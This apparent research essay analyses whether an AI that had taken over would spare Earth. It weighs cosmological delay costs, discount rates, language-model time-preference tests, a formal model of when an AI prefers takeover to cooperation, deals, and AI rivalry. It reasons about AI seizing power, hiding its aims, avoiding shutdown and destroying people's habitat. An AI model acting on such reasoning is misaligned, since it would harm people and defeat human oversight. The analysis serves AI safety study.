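The hint that dark energy is changing remains, however. In *Stable cosmology under flexible covariances*, Kolonia, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether researchers might have misjudged their error bars, and found that the data still favored changing dark energy. The final results of the Dark Energy Survey, a separate 20-year project, don't quite fit the standard model either, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026).

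Lahav and Shah give another reason to doubt each side. If dark energy is constant, the cosmological data imply that the three kinds of neutrino, a very light particle, have a smaller combined mass than laboratory experiments allow. If it is changing, it must have grown stronger before it weakened, which the simplest theories can't explain. Cosmologists remain divided. In *Dark energy could be fading*, Schilling (2026) quotes Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, as very convinced by the DESI result. George Efstathiou of Cambridge is more confident that the DESI team's interpretation is wrong than the team is that its result isn't a fluke.

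Lahav and Shah calculate that if dark energy is weakening as the best-fitting formula describes, matter will dominate the universe again in about 6 billion years. The expansion would then keep slowing forever, so a delay of a month, or even a million years, would put no galaxy permanently out of the AI's reach. The delay would still waste some starlight, and other civilisations might claim territory first. This forecast extends a formula fitted to past observations far into the future, so it is much less certain than the observations.

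In some scenarios where dark energy weakens, the expansion reverses and the universe collapses in a "Big Crunch". Schilling calls this a remote possibility. A Big Crunch would give the AI a deadline, as a Big Rip would, but if the deadline were billions of years away, a delay of a month would still be a tiny fraction of the time available.

A patient AI would lose little by waiting a month, whatever cosmologists are likely to discover. If dark energy does turn out to be weakening, the AI would lose even less by waiting, but people would be just as dangerous to it, so it would be willing to wait even longer to make itself safe from them.

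## What a delay costs an AI that discounts the future

An impatient AI loses the same galaxies by waiting as a patient one, and whatever it still reaches is worth less to it. If the AI's discount rate is *r* per year and sparing Earth sets its plans back by *T* years, this second loss is a fraction

1 − e^(−*rT*)

of everything it could have had. When *rT* is small, the formula gives almost exactly *rT*, so an AI that discounts at 1 percent a year loses about a twelfth of 1 percent by waiting a month.

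| Discount rate per year | Loss from 1 month | Loss from 1 year | Loss from 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 1 part in 1.2 million | 1 part in 100,000 | 1 part in 10,000 |
| 1% | 0.083% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 0.83% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 100% | 8% | 63% | over 99.99% |

The AI also loses one part in 60 billion of the prize for each month of delay, because galaxies pass out of reach. This adds to the loss from discounting, which is the larger of the two once *r* exceeds about one part in 5 billion a year, or 0.00000002 percent. At that rate, the AI would value a prize half as much if it had to wait 3.5 billion years for it, so almost any impatience matters more than the expansion of the universe.

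In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt starts to worry about impatience when the AI loses much more than a millionth of the value of settling the cosmos by waiting a month. A loss of one millionth a month corresponds to a discount rate of 0.0012 percent a year. An AI with that rate would be extremely patient by human standards, since it would value a prize 58,000 years away at half of what the same prize is worth today. Governments deciding whether to build a railway commonly discount at a few percent a year, more than a thousand times that rate. If sparing Earth delayed the AI by a year instead of a month, the same loss would correspond to a rate of 0.0001 percent a year.

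The line also depends on how much the AI cares about people. The condition under which a patient AI spares Earth gains one term:

*w* > *T* / 5 billion + *rT* + *p*

As before, *w* is the share of its resources the AI would give up for people, and *p* is the danger they pose to it. If the delay is a month and *p* is zero, an AI with a *w* of one in a thousand would spare Earth at any discount rate up to 1.2 percent a year. With a *w* of one in a billion, it would spare Earth only at rates up to 0.0000012 percent a year.

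### A smaller prize

People in this debate seldom mention that discounting reduces the present value of the whole cosmos, as well as the share of that value left after a delay. The centre of the Milky Way is about 26,000 light years away, so to an AI that discounts at 1 percent a year, a star there is worth at most e^(−260) as much as a star it could use today, which is less than one part in 10¹¹². The Andromeda galaxy is about a hundred times farther away. Such an AI would compare Earth with the rest of the Solar System and the nearby stars, and the other 20 billion galaxies would not affect its decision.

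To see where its interest lies, suppose probes leave now in every direction at almost the speed of light. After *t* years they have reached everything within *t* light years, a volume that grows as *t*³. Seen from today, holding that volume is worth an amount proportional to

*t*³ e^(−*rt*)

Each year the volume grows by a fraction 3/*t*, while discounting reduces its value by a fraction *r*. The discounted value therefore rises until the two fractions are equal, at *t* = 3/*r*, and then falls. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, it peaks after 300 years, at a distance of 300 light years.

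The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how much the AI stands to gain. Near the Sun there is about one star per 350 cubic light years. If each star is discounted by how long the AI takes to reach it, the total is 8π / (350*r*³) stars. This formula holds only where stars are evenly spread, so the second row of the table below uses a count of the Milky Way's stars instead.

| Discount rate per year | Distance at the peak | All the stars it could settle, as a number of stars held today | Loss from a month's delay |
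|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 2,000 billion billion | 25 billion stars |
| 0.001% | 300,000 light years | 75 billion | 60,000 stars |
| 1% | 300 light years | 70,000 | 60 stars |
| 10% | 30 light years | 70 | half a star |
| 100% | 3 light years | the Sun and very little else | 8% of the Sun's worth |

Slower probes would shrink the prize further. At half the speed of light, each total for the nearby stars would fall to an eighth.

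Earth itself is valuable to the most impatient AIs. An AI that discounts at 100 percent a year cares about little beyond the Solar System, and Earth contains about half of all the rock and metal in the four inner planets. Such an AI would also want a complete Dyson swarm as soon as possible, because the Sun is nearly all it stands to gain. Even the gap that lets sunlight reach Earth would take up 14 parts in a million of the swarm, so the AI would lose more than Greenblatt's one part in a million unless collectors farther out recovered nearly all of the light.

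Measured in stars, though, a more impatient AI loses less from a delay. A patient AI loses 25 billion stars from a month's delay, while an AI with a 10 percent discount rate loses about half a star. Impatience therefore makes sparing Earth a larger sacrifice for an AI that weighs fractional losses, but may make it a smaller one for an AI that weighs absolute losses.

An impatient AI would still reach the distant galaxies eventually, without ever having planned to. After a thousand years, the next unsettled stars would still be only a few years away from its outermost probes, and it would want them as much as it had wanted the first ones.

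### A rate that falls over time

Everything so far assumes exponential discounting, in which the AI takes off the same percentage every year for ever. People tend to discount hyperbolically. They mark things down steeply over the first days or months and much more gently after that. The usual formula values a prize *t* years away at

1 / (1 + *kt*)

of the same prize today, where *k* is the rate at the start. With *k* and *r* both at 1 percent, the two kinds of AI behave alike for decades. After a century, the exponential AI values a prize at 37 percent and the hyperbolic one at 50 percent. After a thousand years, the figures are 0.005 percent and 9 percent. After a million years, the hyperbolic AI still values the prize at a ten-thousandth, and the exponential AI's figure has over 4,000 zeros after the decimal point.

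This nearly restores the patient AI's view of the cosmos. Most reachable galaxies are billions of years away, where the hyperbolic AI values a star at roughly a hundred-millionth of a star today. But there are so many that together they are worth 20 trillion stars today, against about 300 million for the whole Milky Way. If a prize is 10 billion years off, one more month takes away only one part in 120 billion of its value, whatever *k* is. The hyperbolic AI would lose more than that from galaxies receding out of reach. So an AI could look quite impatient about money and next month and still lose almost nothing, by its own values, by sparing Earth.

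Hyperbolic discounters change their minds as time passes. Someone may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 when the thirtieth day comes. An AI that foresaw such a change in itself could rewrite itself to stick to its current plan, which gives most weight to the distant galaxies.

An AI might also discount this way even if none of its individual preferences does. Averaging exponential discount functions with different rates produces a rate that falls over time, because the functions with high rates shrink fastest and those with low rates come to make up most of the average. If the rates themselves follow an exponential distribution with average *k*, the average discount factor after time *t* is exactly 1 / (1 + *kt*). If an AI's mind is a jumble of preferences, as Christiano pictures it, a few with low discount rates could dominate its plans for other galaxies even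 if most had high rates. It is less clear that those few would also dominate its plans for the first month, when the preferences with high rates have the most at stake.

### Where a discount rate would come from

Developers could give an AI a discount rate without meaning to. In reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, they often multiply a reward by a fixed factor slightly below one for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a reward 69 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one. A step may be a single word or mouse click, so an AI that adopted this discount rate as its own would care very little about tomorrow, and even less about settling other stars. But an AI trained on short tasks might instead learn to want something regardless of when it happens, just as an agent trained to collect coins learned to go to a particular place instead.

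An AI that expects it might be shut down can act just like an impatient one. If it expects a 50 percent chance each year that its developers will replace it with a system that has other goals, it should value a reward a year away at half as much as the same reward now. That is a discount rate of about 69 percent. But a successful takeover ends this risk, because nobody is left to replace the AI. Such an AI would be in a great hurry to seize power, but could be as patient as any other AI after that.

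The AI would still face some risks between the takeover and the launch of its probes, such as a revolt or a fault that spread through all its copies. If it had a one-in-83,000 chance per year of losing everything this way, a month's delay would reduce its expected gain from settling the cosmos by about a millionth. Competition with other AIs could also force it to hurry, even if it were not impatient.

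Christiano thought that any desire to move fast for its own sake would count as a discount rate for this purpose. He added that an AI with such a desire might still need only a little kindness to let people survive in an unpleasant environment for a while, or to freeze them and revive them later.

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, expects a superintelligent AI to be very patient. He reasons that people are mortal, while an AI can keep backups and has no natural lifespan, so nearly all of its existence lies in the future. This removes one good reason for haste, but even an immortal being could simply prefer sooner to later, and an AI might have learned that preference from human writing.

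### Tests on language models

Researchers have begun to measure time preference in language models, nearly always with questions about money. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) offered models a choice between $1,000 now and $500 to $30,000 after one to 60 months. For each delay, they worked out what later sum a model valued as much as $1,000 now. GPT-4o's answers fit a hyperbolic curve closely and an exponential one poorly. Larger models generally fit the hyperbolic curve better, though the researchers left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve. They concluded that the larger models put considerable weight on the future. It would be good for Earth if the same curve held over five billion years, but such tests cannot show whether it does.

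*EconEvals* (2025), a set of economic tests for language models, asked 16 models to choose on a user's behalf between $100 immediately and a larger sum in a month, six months, a year or five years. The yearly interest rate that best matched a model's choices ranged from 3.8 percent for GPT-5 mini to 11.4 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The newer models were generally more consistent. GPT-5's rate stayed between 4.7 and 5.4 percent at every delay, close to exponential discounting, but Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 24.8 percent over one month to 9 percent over five years.

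GPT-5's overall rate of 4.9 percent may not be a true discount rate. If it were, a month's delay would reduce the value of its prize by 0.4 percent, which is 4,000 times Greenblatt's danger threshold. But even a perfectly patient investor takes $100 now over $103 in a year if a safe bank account pays 5 percent. The models were advising a person who could use such an account, and their training data included a great deal about interest rates. In one answer, Gemini 3 Pro chose $100 now over $105 a month later because the payer might default, the user might need cash, and $5 was too little to justify waiting. An AI with no impatience could give the same reasons. When the researchers told the models which interest rate the user wanted, nearly all of them applied it correctly at least 94 percent of the time, so the rates they use when advising a user may reveal little about what they would want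 for themselves.

Other tests have produced very different figures. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave small Qwen3 models a standard 27-choice questionnaire that psychologists use on people. The models' values of *k* were between an eighth and a third of the human figure of about 0.013 per day, so they would halve the value of a sum after a delay of roughly eight to 20 months, compared with two and a half months for people. Even these lower discount rates start at 58 percent a year or more, several times the highest overall rate in *EconEvals*. Step-by-step reasoning made a version with 4 billion parameters favour the present more and one with 8 billion favour it less.

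Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether a model could take a deadline into account. They offered the smaller model $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years, and in many of the questions the money had to arrive within one to five years. Only the six-month option could meet that deadline, yet the model picked the ten-year option about half the time, depending mostly on the order of the options. Of the 29 other models they tested, only leading commercial ones such as Claude, o3 and GPT-5.4 chose sensibly at least 95 percent of the time.

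*Artificial Finance* (2025) compared seven models with people in 53 countries and found that the models clustered at the patient end. Several were even more patient, giving answers that implied they would rather receive the same sum later than now. An AI that really had this preference would gain by delaying the settlement of space. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models choices between sums of up to about $85 and found that most didn't become steadily more willing to wait as the reward for waiting rose.

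One experiment came a little closer to testing the AI's own preferences. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) found that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later rewards when prompted to look to the future. They also report that models that reasoned correctly about time took a future-oriented view of themselves as AI decision makers. But a model's description of its outlook is weak evidence about what it would do with real power, especially when a sentence in the prompt can shift its choices.

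All of these tests are also far too coarse for the question about Earth. The smallest premium in *EconEvals* was ten cents on $100 over a month, or 1.2 percent a year, which is a thousand times Greenblatt's danger line. An AI on that line would ask for about 0.6 cents to wait five years for $100. The tests therefore can't show whether a model that always chose to wait is patient enough to spare Earth or hundreds of times too impatient.

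### Impatience before a takeover

An AI has to take over before it can decide what to do with Earth, and impatience can make a takeover less appealing. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt argues that much of what an impatient AI would gain may have lost its value to the AI by the time the takeover is complete, and that such an AI is also more likely to accept a deal from people.

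Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models the choice directly. An AI earns one unit of reward per step and values each step at a fraction γ of the one before. People shut it down with probability *q* at every step. If it cooperates, its expected reward is

1 / (1 − γ(1 − *q*))

If it takes over, it pays a cost *C*, misses one step's reward and is then safe for ever, which is worth

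γ / (1 − γ) − *C*

With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a 1 percent risk of shutdown at each step, cooperation is worth about 50 steps' reward, and takeover is worth 99 minus whatever reward the AI loses by carrying it out. The AI should take over unless that loss exceeds about 49 steps' reward. If γ is 0.9, cooperation is worth 9.2 and takeover is worth at most 9, so the AI should cooperate even if it would lose nothing by taking over.

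For a free takeover, the two expressions are equal at the threshold γ = 1 / (1 + √*q*). If a step is a year and the risk of shutdown is 1 percent, only AIs that discount at less than 10 percent a year prefer takeover, but at a 25 percent risk, so do those that discount at up to 50 percent. The more often developers replace their models, the more impatient an AI has to be before it prefers to cooperate.

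Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which makes it look more attractive than it would be. He also assumes that the AI earns no more per step after a takeover than before, which makes it look much less attractive, because the AI could go on to gain the Sun and the stars. If that took five years, the wait would reduce the value of the gain by 5 percent at a discount rate of 1 percent, by 39 percent at a rate of 10 percent, and by over 99 percent at a rate of 100 percent. Even at 10 percent, more than half the value would remain, and the gain would be immensely larger than anything the AI's developers were giving it.

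So impatience endangers Earth at far lower discount rates than those that discourage a takeover. If an AI would give up a millionth of its resources for people, a month's delay to spare Earth becomes too great a loss at a discount rate of 0.0012 percent a year. Takeover loses most of its appeal only at rates of many tens of percent. At rates in between, the AI would still want to take over but would not wait a month to spare Earth. Rates of a few percent, which people use for money and models have learned to imitate, fall in this range.

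Deals work best with the most impatient AIs. Suppose an AI gives a takeover even odds of success and expects it to take five years. With a discount rate of 100 percent, the attempt is worth about a third of 1 percent of the same prize delivered today, so people could outbid the takeover with an offer about 300 times smaller than the prize, if they could deliver it immediately. A patient AI would want half the prize. People can't offer stars, but computing time or money for the AI's own projects might satisfy an AI that hardly cares about anything more than a year away. An impatient AI would also have less reason to hide its aims for years while it waited for a good opportunity.

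### Patience and the value of human work

Thompson reaches the conclusion that patience protects people by a different route, in which the AI cares nothing for them at all. His AI wants zinc, perhaps to make paperclips, and people produce zinc. If it is too strong for any government to punish and people have nowhere to flee, it can steal everything they have or tax them and leave enough that they keep working. Stealing brings in *S* at once but only a small amount *s* in each later period, because people who have lost everything produce little. Taxing brings in a moderate amount *τ* every time. The AI values each period at a fraction δ of the one before, and it taxes if

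δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *τ*

Under this condition, the future output that looting would destroy must be worth at least as much to the AI as the extra loot today. With *S* at 100, *τ* at 30 and *s* at 5, the AI taxes as long as its discount rate is below about 36 percent per period. This test is much easier to meet than Greenblatt's. Thompson applies the same logic to pollution, so a patient AI would keep its own industry clean enough for people to keep producing.

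In another version of the model, even an AI with only one chance to grab what people have might not ruin them. People can refuse to make more zinc than they need, which leaves nothing worth stealing. An AI that is patient enough pays for zinc in advance and waits for them to make it. Thompson admits that an AI with a lasting interest in human output might also act like a rational slave owner, keeping people healthy and productive but hardly free.

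All of this depends on the AI needing what people make. Thompson defends this assumption with Ricardo's argument about trade. Even if an AI were better than people at producing zinc, it might leave the job to them so that it could use its computing power for harder problems, such as interstellar engineering. Yudkowsky's objection to Ricardo applies here too, since the AI could do better still by using people's land and energy for its own machines.

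The model leaves out that option, and adding it can reverse the conclusion. In the example above, suppose the AI can seize the 100 units, spend 170 on machines and then collect 35 units per period from them instead of 30 in tax. The machines pay off over time, so they appeal to a patient AI. If its discount rate is below 5 percent per period, it replaces the people. Between 5 and 36 percent it taxes them, and above 36 percent it robs them.

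Industrial growth would give the AI even more reason to choose machines over people. If its industry started at the size of the human economy and doubled every month, human output would be less than a thousandth of the AI's within ten months. By then, keeping Earth cool enough for human taxpayers would hold back an industry worth far more than their taxes. Thompson's mechanism is most plausible in the first weeks or months after a takeover, when the AI may still rely on human workers to run mines and power stations. Greenblatt similarly thinks that an AI might keep people alive at first because it needs human allies.

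Thompson suggests that people could bribe even a self-sufficient AI to limit the damage it does, and that they would have more reason to find the money if the damage were larger. But the bribe would have to cover what the AI lost by waiting, and after a takeover people would own nothing that the AI couldn't take.

### Training an AI to be patient

In Christiano's exchange with Soares, the participant who estimated a month's delay wondered whether training should teach AIs that low discount rates are better. As far as Earth is concerned, the arithmetic supports this, since a month's delay loses the AI 0.4 percent of the prize at a rate of 5 percent, but only one part in 60 billion at a rate of zero. Some researchers favour training AIs to care only about the short term, because such AIs should have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson would warn that this may backfire by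 making a powerful AI take resources in more harmful ways.

Researchers can already push a model's answers toward the short term or the long term. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found the part of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that handles time and added a fixed pattern of numbers to its internal activity. This multiplied the odds that the model would prefer a long-term answer by about 3.4, though the text got worse when they pushed hardest. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) found that a pattern learned from short-term and long-term answers carried over to advising a user whether to take one sum now or another later, in a test with 768 combinations of amounts and delays. Changing a small model's advice about money is still far from making a superintelligent AI want distant galaxies as much as near ones, and no available test could confirm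 that such an AI's discount rate had fallen below 0.0012 percent.

The bigger drawback is that patience makes a takeover more likely. An AI that values the far future as much as the present has the most to gain from power, the least interest in modest deals, and no objection to waiting years for the right moment. Training an AI to be patient would therefore raise the chance of losing control of the future, which both camps consider the greater harm. In return, people would be treated better after a takeover, but only if the AI cared about them at least slightly.

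If developers learn to give an AI either lasting patience or lasting concern for people, concern is the safer choice. When people pose little danger and the discount rate is well above the rate at which galaxies recede, an AI spares Earth if *w* is greater than *rT*, so making it care a thousand times more about people helps Earth exactly as much as making it a thousand times more patient. But concern would also give it a reason not to seize power from people, while patience would give it a reason to try. Soares would reply that nobody knows how to instil even a slight concern that lasts, but nobody has shown how to instil a lasting discount rate either.

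## Whether the AI weighs the fraction or the absolute amount

The conditions for sparing Earth so far have all measured the AI's concern for people as a share of its resources, *w*. A commenter under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* thought this was a fallacy, because an AI can care slightly about Earth without being willing to give up a small percentage of everything for it. If sparing Earth means losing one galaxy, the AI loses a hundred billion stars, and those stars would be just as useful to it even if it owned billions of other galaxies.

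### Peaches and apples

The commenter imagined a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents. This shopper buys only peaches, rather than filling 1 percent of the pantry with apples. Even a shopper with a modest taste for variety might buy their five favourite fruits and no apples, if apples ranked tenth. Likewise, an AI that likes a living Earth a little and galaxies a lot would take the galaxies. It would spare Earth only if it wanted variety for its own sake, or if it had so many galaxies that one more hardly mattered to it. The commenter concluded that Greenblatt had the default backwards, because slight concern achieves nothing unless the AI has some extra feature that makes it count.

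Greenblatt replied that he was assuming neither a taste for variety nor a declining interest in galaxies. By slight caring, he means being willing to give up between a billionth and a trillionth of one's resources, even after learning that one is extremely rich. He calls the shopper's attitude to apples a slight preference. He agrees that an AI with a slight preference for a living Earth could still ruin it for the sake of the galaxies, but he expects AIs to care in the first sense.

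Another commenter asked why. The commenter suggested that an AI might set aside small shares for so many different things that the galaxies lost by waiting outweighed the share meant for people. Or it might consider each block of resources separately and find each time that spending it on people was only slightly worse than the best use. The commenter thought it weird to consider Greenblatt's version more likely than these without further argument, and put the chance that an AI's own niceness saves people at 25 percent at most. The commenter called Greenblatt's revised figure of 35 percent, for an AI that cares enough to wait six months, high but not crazy.

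### A quarter of a galaxy

Suppose each additional galaxy is worth as much to the AI as its first, and a living Earth adds a fixed amount. A month's delay loses the AI a quarter of a galaxy on average, so it spares Earth only if Earth is worth more to it than about 25 billion stars. This figure can be checked against *A Map of the Universe* (2003), which estimates that radio signals from Earth will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars. A month's delay would lose a sixty-billionth of those, or 33 billion.

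Divided among 8 billion people, the loss comes to three or four stars per person. To accept a year's delay, the AI would have to value every living person at nearly 40 stars, and to accept ten years, at nearly 400.

A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* described an AI of this kind that counts each human it kills as −1 and whatever it can do with a star as +1,000. Killing everyone would then be as bad for it as losing 8 million stars. The reader concluded that the AI would slow its industrial expansion to keep people alive, since 8 million stars are worth far more than the Solar System and far less than everything within reach. But the AI would lose nearly 10,000 stars for every second it delayed, so it would wait only about 14 minutes. For it to wait a month, each death would have to count roughly 3,000 times as much. The reader thought training had only about a 1 percent chance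 of producing even the original, weaker concern for humans.

Another commenter measured the loss in computing power. If each person is allowed 8,000 kilograms of matter, a hundred times an adult's body weight, the commenter estimated that this matter could perform about 10³⁹ operations in one second, as many as all of today's computers would perform in 3 billion years. The commenter thought this ruled out flesh-and-blood humans after a takeover. Yet 8,000 kilograms for each of 8 billion people is only about a hundred-billionth of Earth's mass. Giving up that matter would be an enormous loss to an AI that values the total number of operations, but a negligible one to an AI that values the fraction of resources it controls.

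An AI with strictly proportional values could still spare Earth as part of a trade. If someone credibly offered it more than a quarter of a galaxy, it could accept a month's delay in return.

### Other ways of valuing galaxies

The result changes a great deal if value doesn't rise in proportion to resources. The table compares several cases for a patient AI that faces a month's delay and no danger from people. None of the figures comes from the debate. "First star" means what a single star would be worth to the AI if it owned nothing else. In the first five rows, the last column gives the outcome for an AI that values Earth exactly as much as its first star.

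| How the AI values what it holds | It waits a month if Earth is worth more than | Does it spare Earth? |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the number of stars | 25 billion stars | No |
| By the square root of the number | 0.28 of its first star | Yes |
| Every doubling adds the same amount | 2 parts in 100 billion of a doubling | Yes |
| Up to a limit, with one galaxy enough to get halfway | 1 part in a billion trillion of the limit | Yes |
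| Up to a limit, with all 20 billion galaxies needed to get halfway | 6 billion stars | No |
| It gives people a fixed share, *w* | A share of 1 in 60 billion | Yes, if *w* is a billionth |
| It never kills, whatever the gain | No minimum | People live, but perhaps not on Earth |

The choice is close for an AI that values resources by their square root. A year's delay would lose it more than three times the value of its first star, so it would ruin Earth. An AI that values each doubling of its resources equally has a much larger margin for sparing Earth. Even with a billion times as many galaxies, it would lose the same amount of value from losing a given fraction of them. This is why an AI whose value rises slowly with resources can look just like one that values the fraction it gets.

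An upper limit on the AI's utility protects Earth only if the AI can get close to it. If even the whole reachable universe would bring the AI only halfway to the limit, it wants nearly every galaxy almost as much as the first. A low limit makes delay harmless to the AI, since losing a million galaxies would barely matter to it. But it would still have reason to fear people, because it would lose as much as any other AI if they built a rival that took everything.

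Philosophers sort moral views in much the same way. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, an essay on how difficult it would be to reach a nearly ideal future, gives total utilitarianism as an example of a view on which value has no upper limit, because a larger number of happy people is always better. It considers views on which value levels off more plausible than views on which value keeps rising, but ever more slowly. This is a judgement about ethics, and an AI's training might produce either kind of view. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* adds that most plausible moral views, with or without a limit, are fussy about what counts as a nearly ideal future, and sees little reason to think that more reflection would make people's views less fussy. An AI could be fussy in the same way, so it might not mind losing a few galaxies but still want something other than people on Earth.

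A rule against killing applies however long the delay, but an AI could obey it by moving everyone into shelters and then boiling the oceans. To protect the planet, the rule would also have to forbid destroying people's homes.

### Where a fixed share could come from

Greenblatt's claim that he needs no declining interest in galaxies is correct, at least as mathematics. Let *G* be the number of galaxies the AI could obtain without delay and *c* the fraction it loses by waiting. Suppose Earth's survival multiplies the value of its galaxies by (1 + *w*) instead of adding a fixed amount. The AI then spares Earth if

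(1 − *c*) *G* (1 + *w*) > *G*

which for small numbers is the same as *w* > *c*. The number of galaxies cancels out. An AI like this wants its last galaxy as much as its first, but every galaxy is worth very slightly less to it if it got there by killing people. Some people feel this way about money. A man who cheated his sister out of an inheritance might enjoy every pound of it a little less, so the larger the inheritance, the more his guilt takes from him.

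An AI could also come to care about shares through internal bargaining. One commenter granted that caring about shares describes humans quite well, and also "parliaments of subagents", meaning minds in which separate preferences bargain with one another. Suppose one subagent wants to leave people alone and has a claim to a billionth of the AI's future resources, or 20 galaxies. If sparing Earth delays expansion by a month, the other subagents lose a quarter of a galaxy in total, so they would accept one of the 20 galaxies as compensation. Earth would then survive even if each of the others valued galaxies in strict proportion to their number.

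This stops working if there are too many preferences to satisfy. If the AI divided everything equally among a million preferences, people's share would be 60,000 times what a month's delay requires. With more than 60 billion, their share would be too small. Another commenter doubted that the bargaining would last, because an AI that wanted stable goals might let one motive win outright, and gave about even odds that an AI would end up maximising whatever it wanted most.

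There is also only one Earth, so an AI's preferences about it can conflict. The commenter with the peaches pointed out that if small motives to spare the planet count, so do small motives to remake it. An AI might want to fill Earth with other intelligent life, make it beautiful or maximise the number of law-abiding inhabitants, and kill everyone in the process. Greenblatt answered that his estimates allowed for such motives, and that the AI could use a small share of its resources to keep people alive elsewhere while it did something destructive with Earth. That would help the people, but the AI's strongest preference about Earth would still decide what happened to the planet.

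### What people would refuse to do

Greenblatt's main evidence that minds can care in the way he describes is that even fairly utilitarian people would not kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. They should by a simple utilitarian count, because a hundred billion stars with 10 billion people around each would hold 10²¹ people, over 100 billion times as many as are alive now. Anyone who accepts that calculation and still refuses must care about something besides the total.

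It is harder to tell what that something is. A person might refuse because of a rule against killing, because an extra galaxy would be of no use, or because nobody can imagine a hundred billion stars. People asked about Earth also live there, but Greenblatt's example of aliens who want to keep their own planet removes that complication. If the offer rose from one galaxy to a million, someone following a rule would still refuse, while someone weighing the size of the offer might accept. Neither answer would be good evidence for a fixed share in particular.

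People are also much stricter about killing on purpose than about causing deaths as a by-product. Those who would never murder a stranger still drive cars and burn coal, which kill strangers every year. An AI with a similar conscience might refuse to kill anyone on purpose but still build factories that make Earth too hot to live on.

Several commenters doubted that humans would be so kind to aliens. One imagined a planet of conscious beings whose conventional morality tells them to build a machine that turns them all into paperclips, including their children, and argued that many humans would demand violent intervention whatever the aliens wanted. This is a weak counterexample, because those humans would be trying to save the children and wouldn't stand to gain a galaxy. Another commenter gave a closer parallel to Earth, suggesting that humans might upload the aliens with or without their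 consent, because computers built from their planet could run vastly more minds. A third, who had read the calculations about computing power, suspected that on reflection they would prefer a universe without biological humans. They called this thought "kind of heretical" but weren't convinced it was wrong.

Even if nearly everyone would refuse, that is evidence from only one species. According to *niceness is unnatural*, human kindness has many specific details, and a very different mind would probably fill them in so differently that people wouldn't recognise the result as kindness.

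One participant objected that AIs are not random draws from all possible minds, because developers are trying to duplicate human ones. The reply was that developers grow AIs by a process they don't fully understand, and steer only their outward behaviour, hoping that the mind behind it matches.

Human refusals show that a fairly intelligent mind can turn down a galaxy to spare people who are in the way, but they are poor evidence of how common such minds are. Better evidence would come from AIs in situations where sparing someone meant giving up a great deal. Existing tests of patience mostly ask models about money and don't cover such situations.

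### Would training remove it?

Someone who would pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000 is insensitive to scale. One commenter thought it "absolutely bonkers" to expect this of a superintelligence. The commenter saw giving a billionth of one's resources to something, regardless of how much that billionth could buy, as a quirk of human minds, and argued that a very capable AI would be unlikely to keep such a quirk because having it in general would make the AI worse at many other things. The commenter who had granted that thinking in shares suits humans also thought it a bad fit for AIs trained by reinforcement learning. Greenblatt replied that a superintelligence might well have preferences that don't rise in proportion to the amount at stake, or that concern more than the final arrangement of matter, and that these preferences might be very inhuman.

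The objection works against an AI that cannot tell a large number from a small one, but not against the AI whose value is multiplied by (1 + *w*) when Earth survives. That AI wants two galaxies twice as much as one. It would accept the same gambles and build the same factories as an AI that cared only about galaxies, except when people's survival was at stake. Developers training it for ability would have no occasion to correct it unless the tasks often set people's lives against results, and in those tasks they would presumably reward the AI for sparing people.

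Training is more likely to change an AI that values each doubling of its resources equally, because such an AI is cautious about risk. Offered either 10 billion galaxies for certain or an even chance of 5 billion or 16 billion, it takes the 10 billion, although the gamble is worth 10.5 billion on average. Reinforcement learning usually rewards the highest average score, so it could train this caution away. But an AI may not come to value galaxies the way it values scores. Many training tasks also have a maximum score, such as passing every test of a program. These tasks teach an AI little about whether a second galaxy is worth as much as the first.

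### Priorities too small to act on

An AI that cares in Greenblatt's sense might still neglect people, as organisations neglect tiny priorities, because even a small project takes some planning and coordination. Greenblatt considers this unlikely.

The time spent thinking about Earth would hardly matter to a patient AI. If it delayed everything else by a day, the AI would lose about one part in 2 trillion of the reachable universe. The AI could also assign a copy of itself to think only about Earth. But that copy would need the authority to hold back the factories, and the AI might not give that authority to a copy whose concern made up a billionth of the AI's values.

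Timing makes the AI more likely to neglect Earth. Earth needs only a tiny share of everything the AI will ever own, but it needs nearly all of that share in the first months. If the AI's industry doubles every month, keeping the planet cool will soon mean giving up most of its potential growth on Earth. An AI that set aside a billionth of each month's output for people would have almost nothing to offer them when the seas began to warm. To save them, it would have to make a large sacrifice now in return for galaxies it won't reach for billions of years. A consistent planner would do this, but an AI that budgeted one period at a time, as governments and companies do, would not.

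The commenter with the peaches described another way for a slight concern to disappear. Suppose the AI chooses partly at random, and picks option *i*, which it values at *v*ᵢ, with probability

*P*(*i*) = exp(*v*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*v*ⱼ)

where the sum runs over all its options. Such an AI usually picks what it values most but sometimes picks something else. If it could preserve Earth in a single act, it might do so 1 percent of the time. If preserving Earth took three steps, and it chose afresh with the same odds at each one, it would see the plan through only one time in a million. So an AI that occasionally answers, when asked, that it would save Earth might almost never do it. Sparing the real Earth would take months of restraint in a vast number of factories. The AI could avoid most of these chances to change its mind by deciding once, early on, and building a limit on heat into every factory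 from the start.

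## When the AI has rivals

If several AIs share power after a takeover, even a patient AI can have a strong reason to hurry. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano points out that an AI that builds a couple of days faster than the others can end up with a much larger share of everything, even though the AIs as a group gain almost nothing from building that much faster. He thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover.

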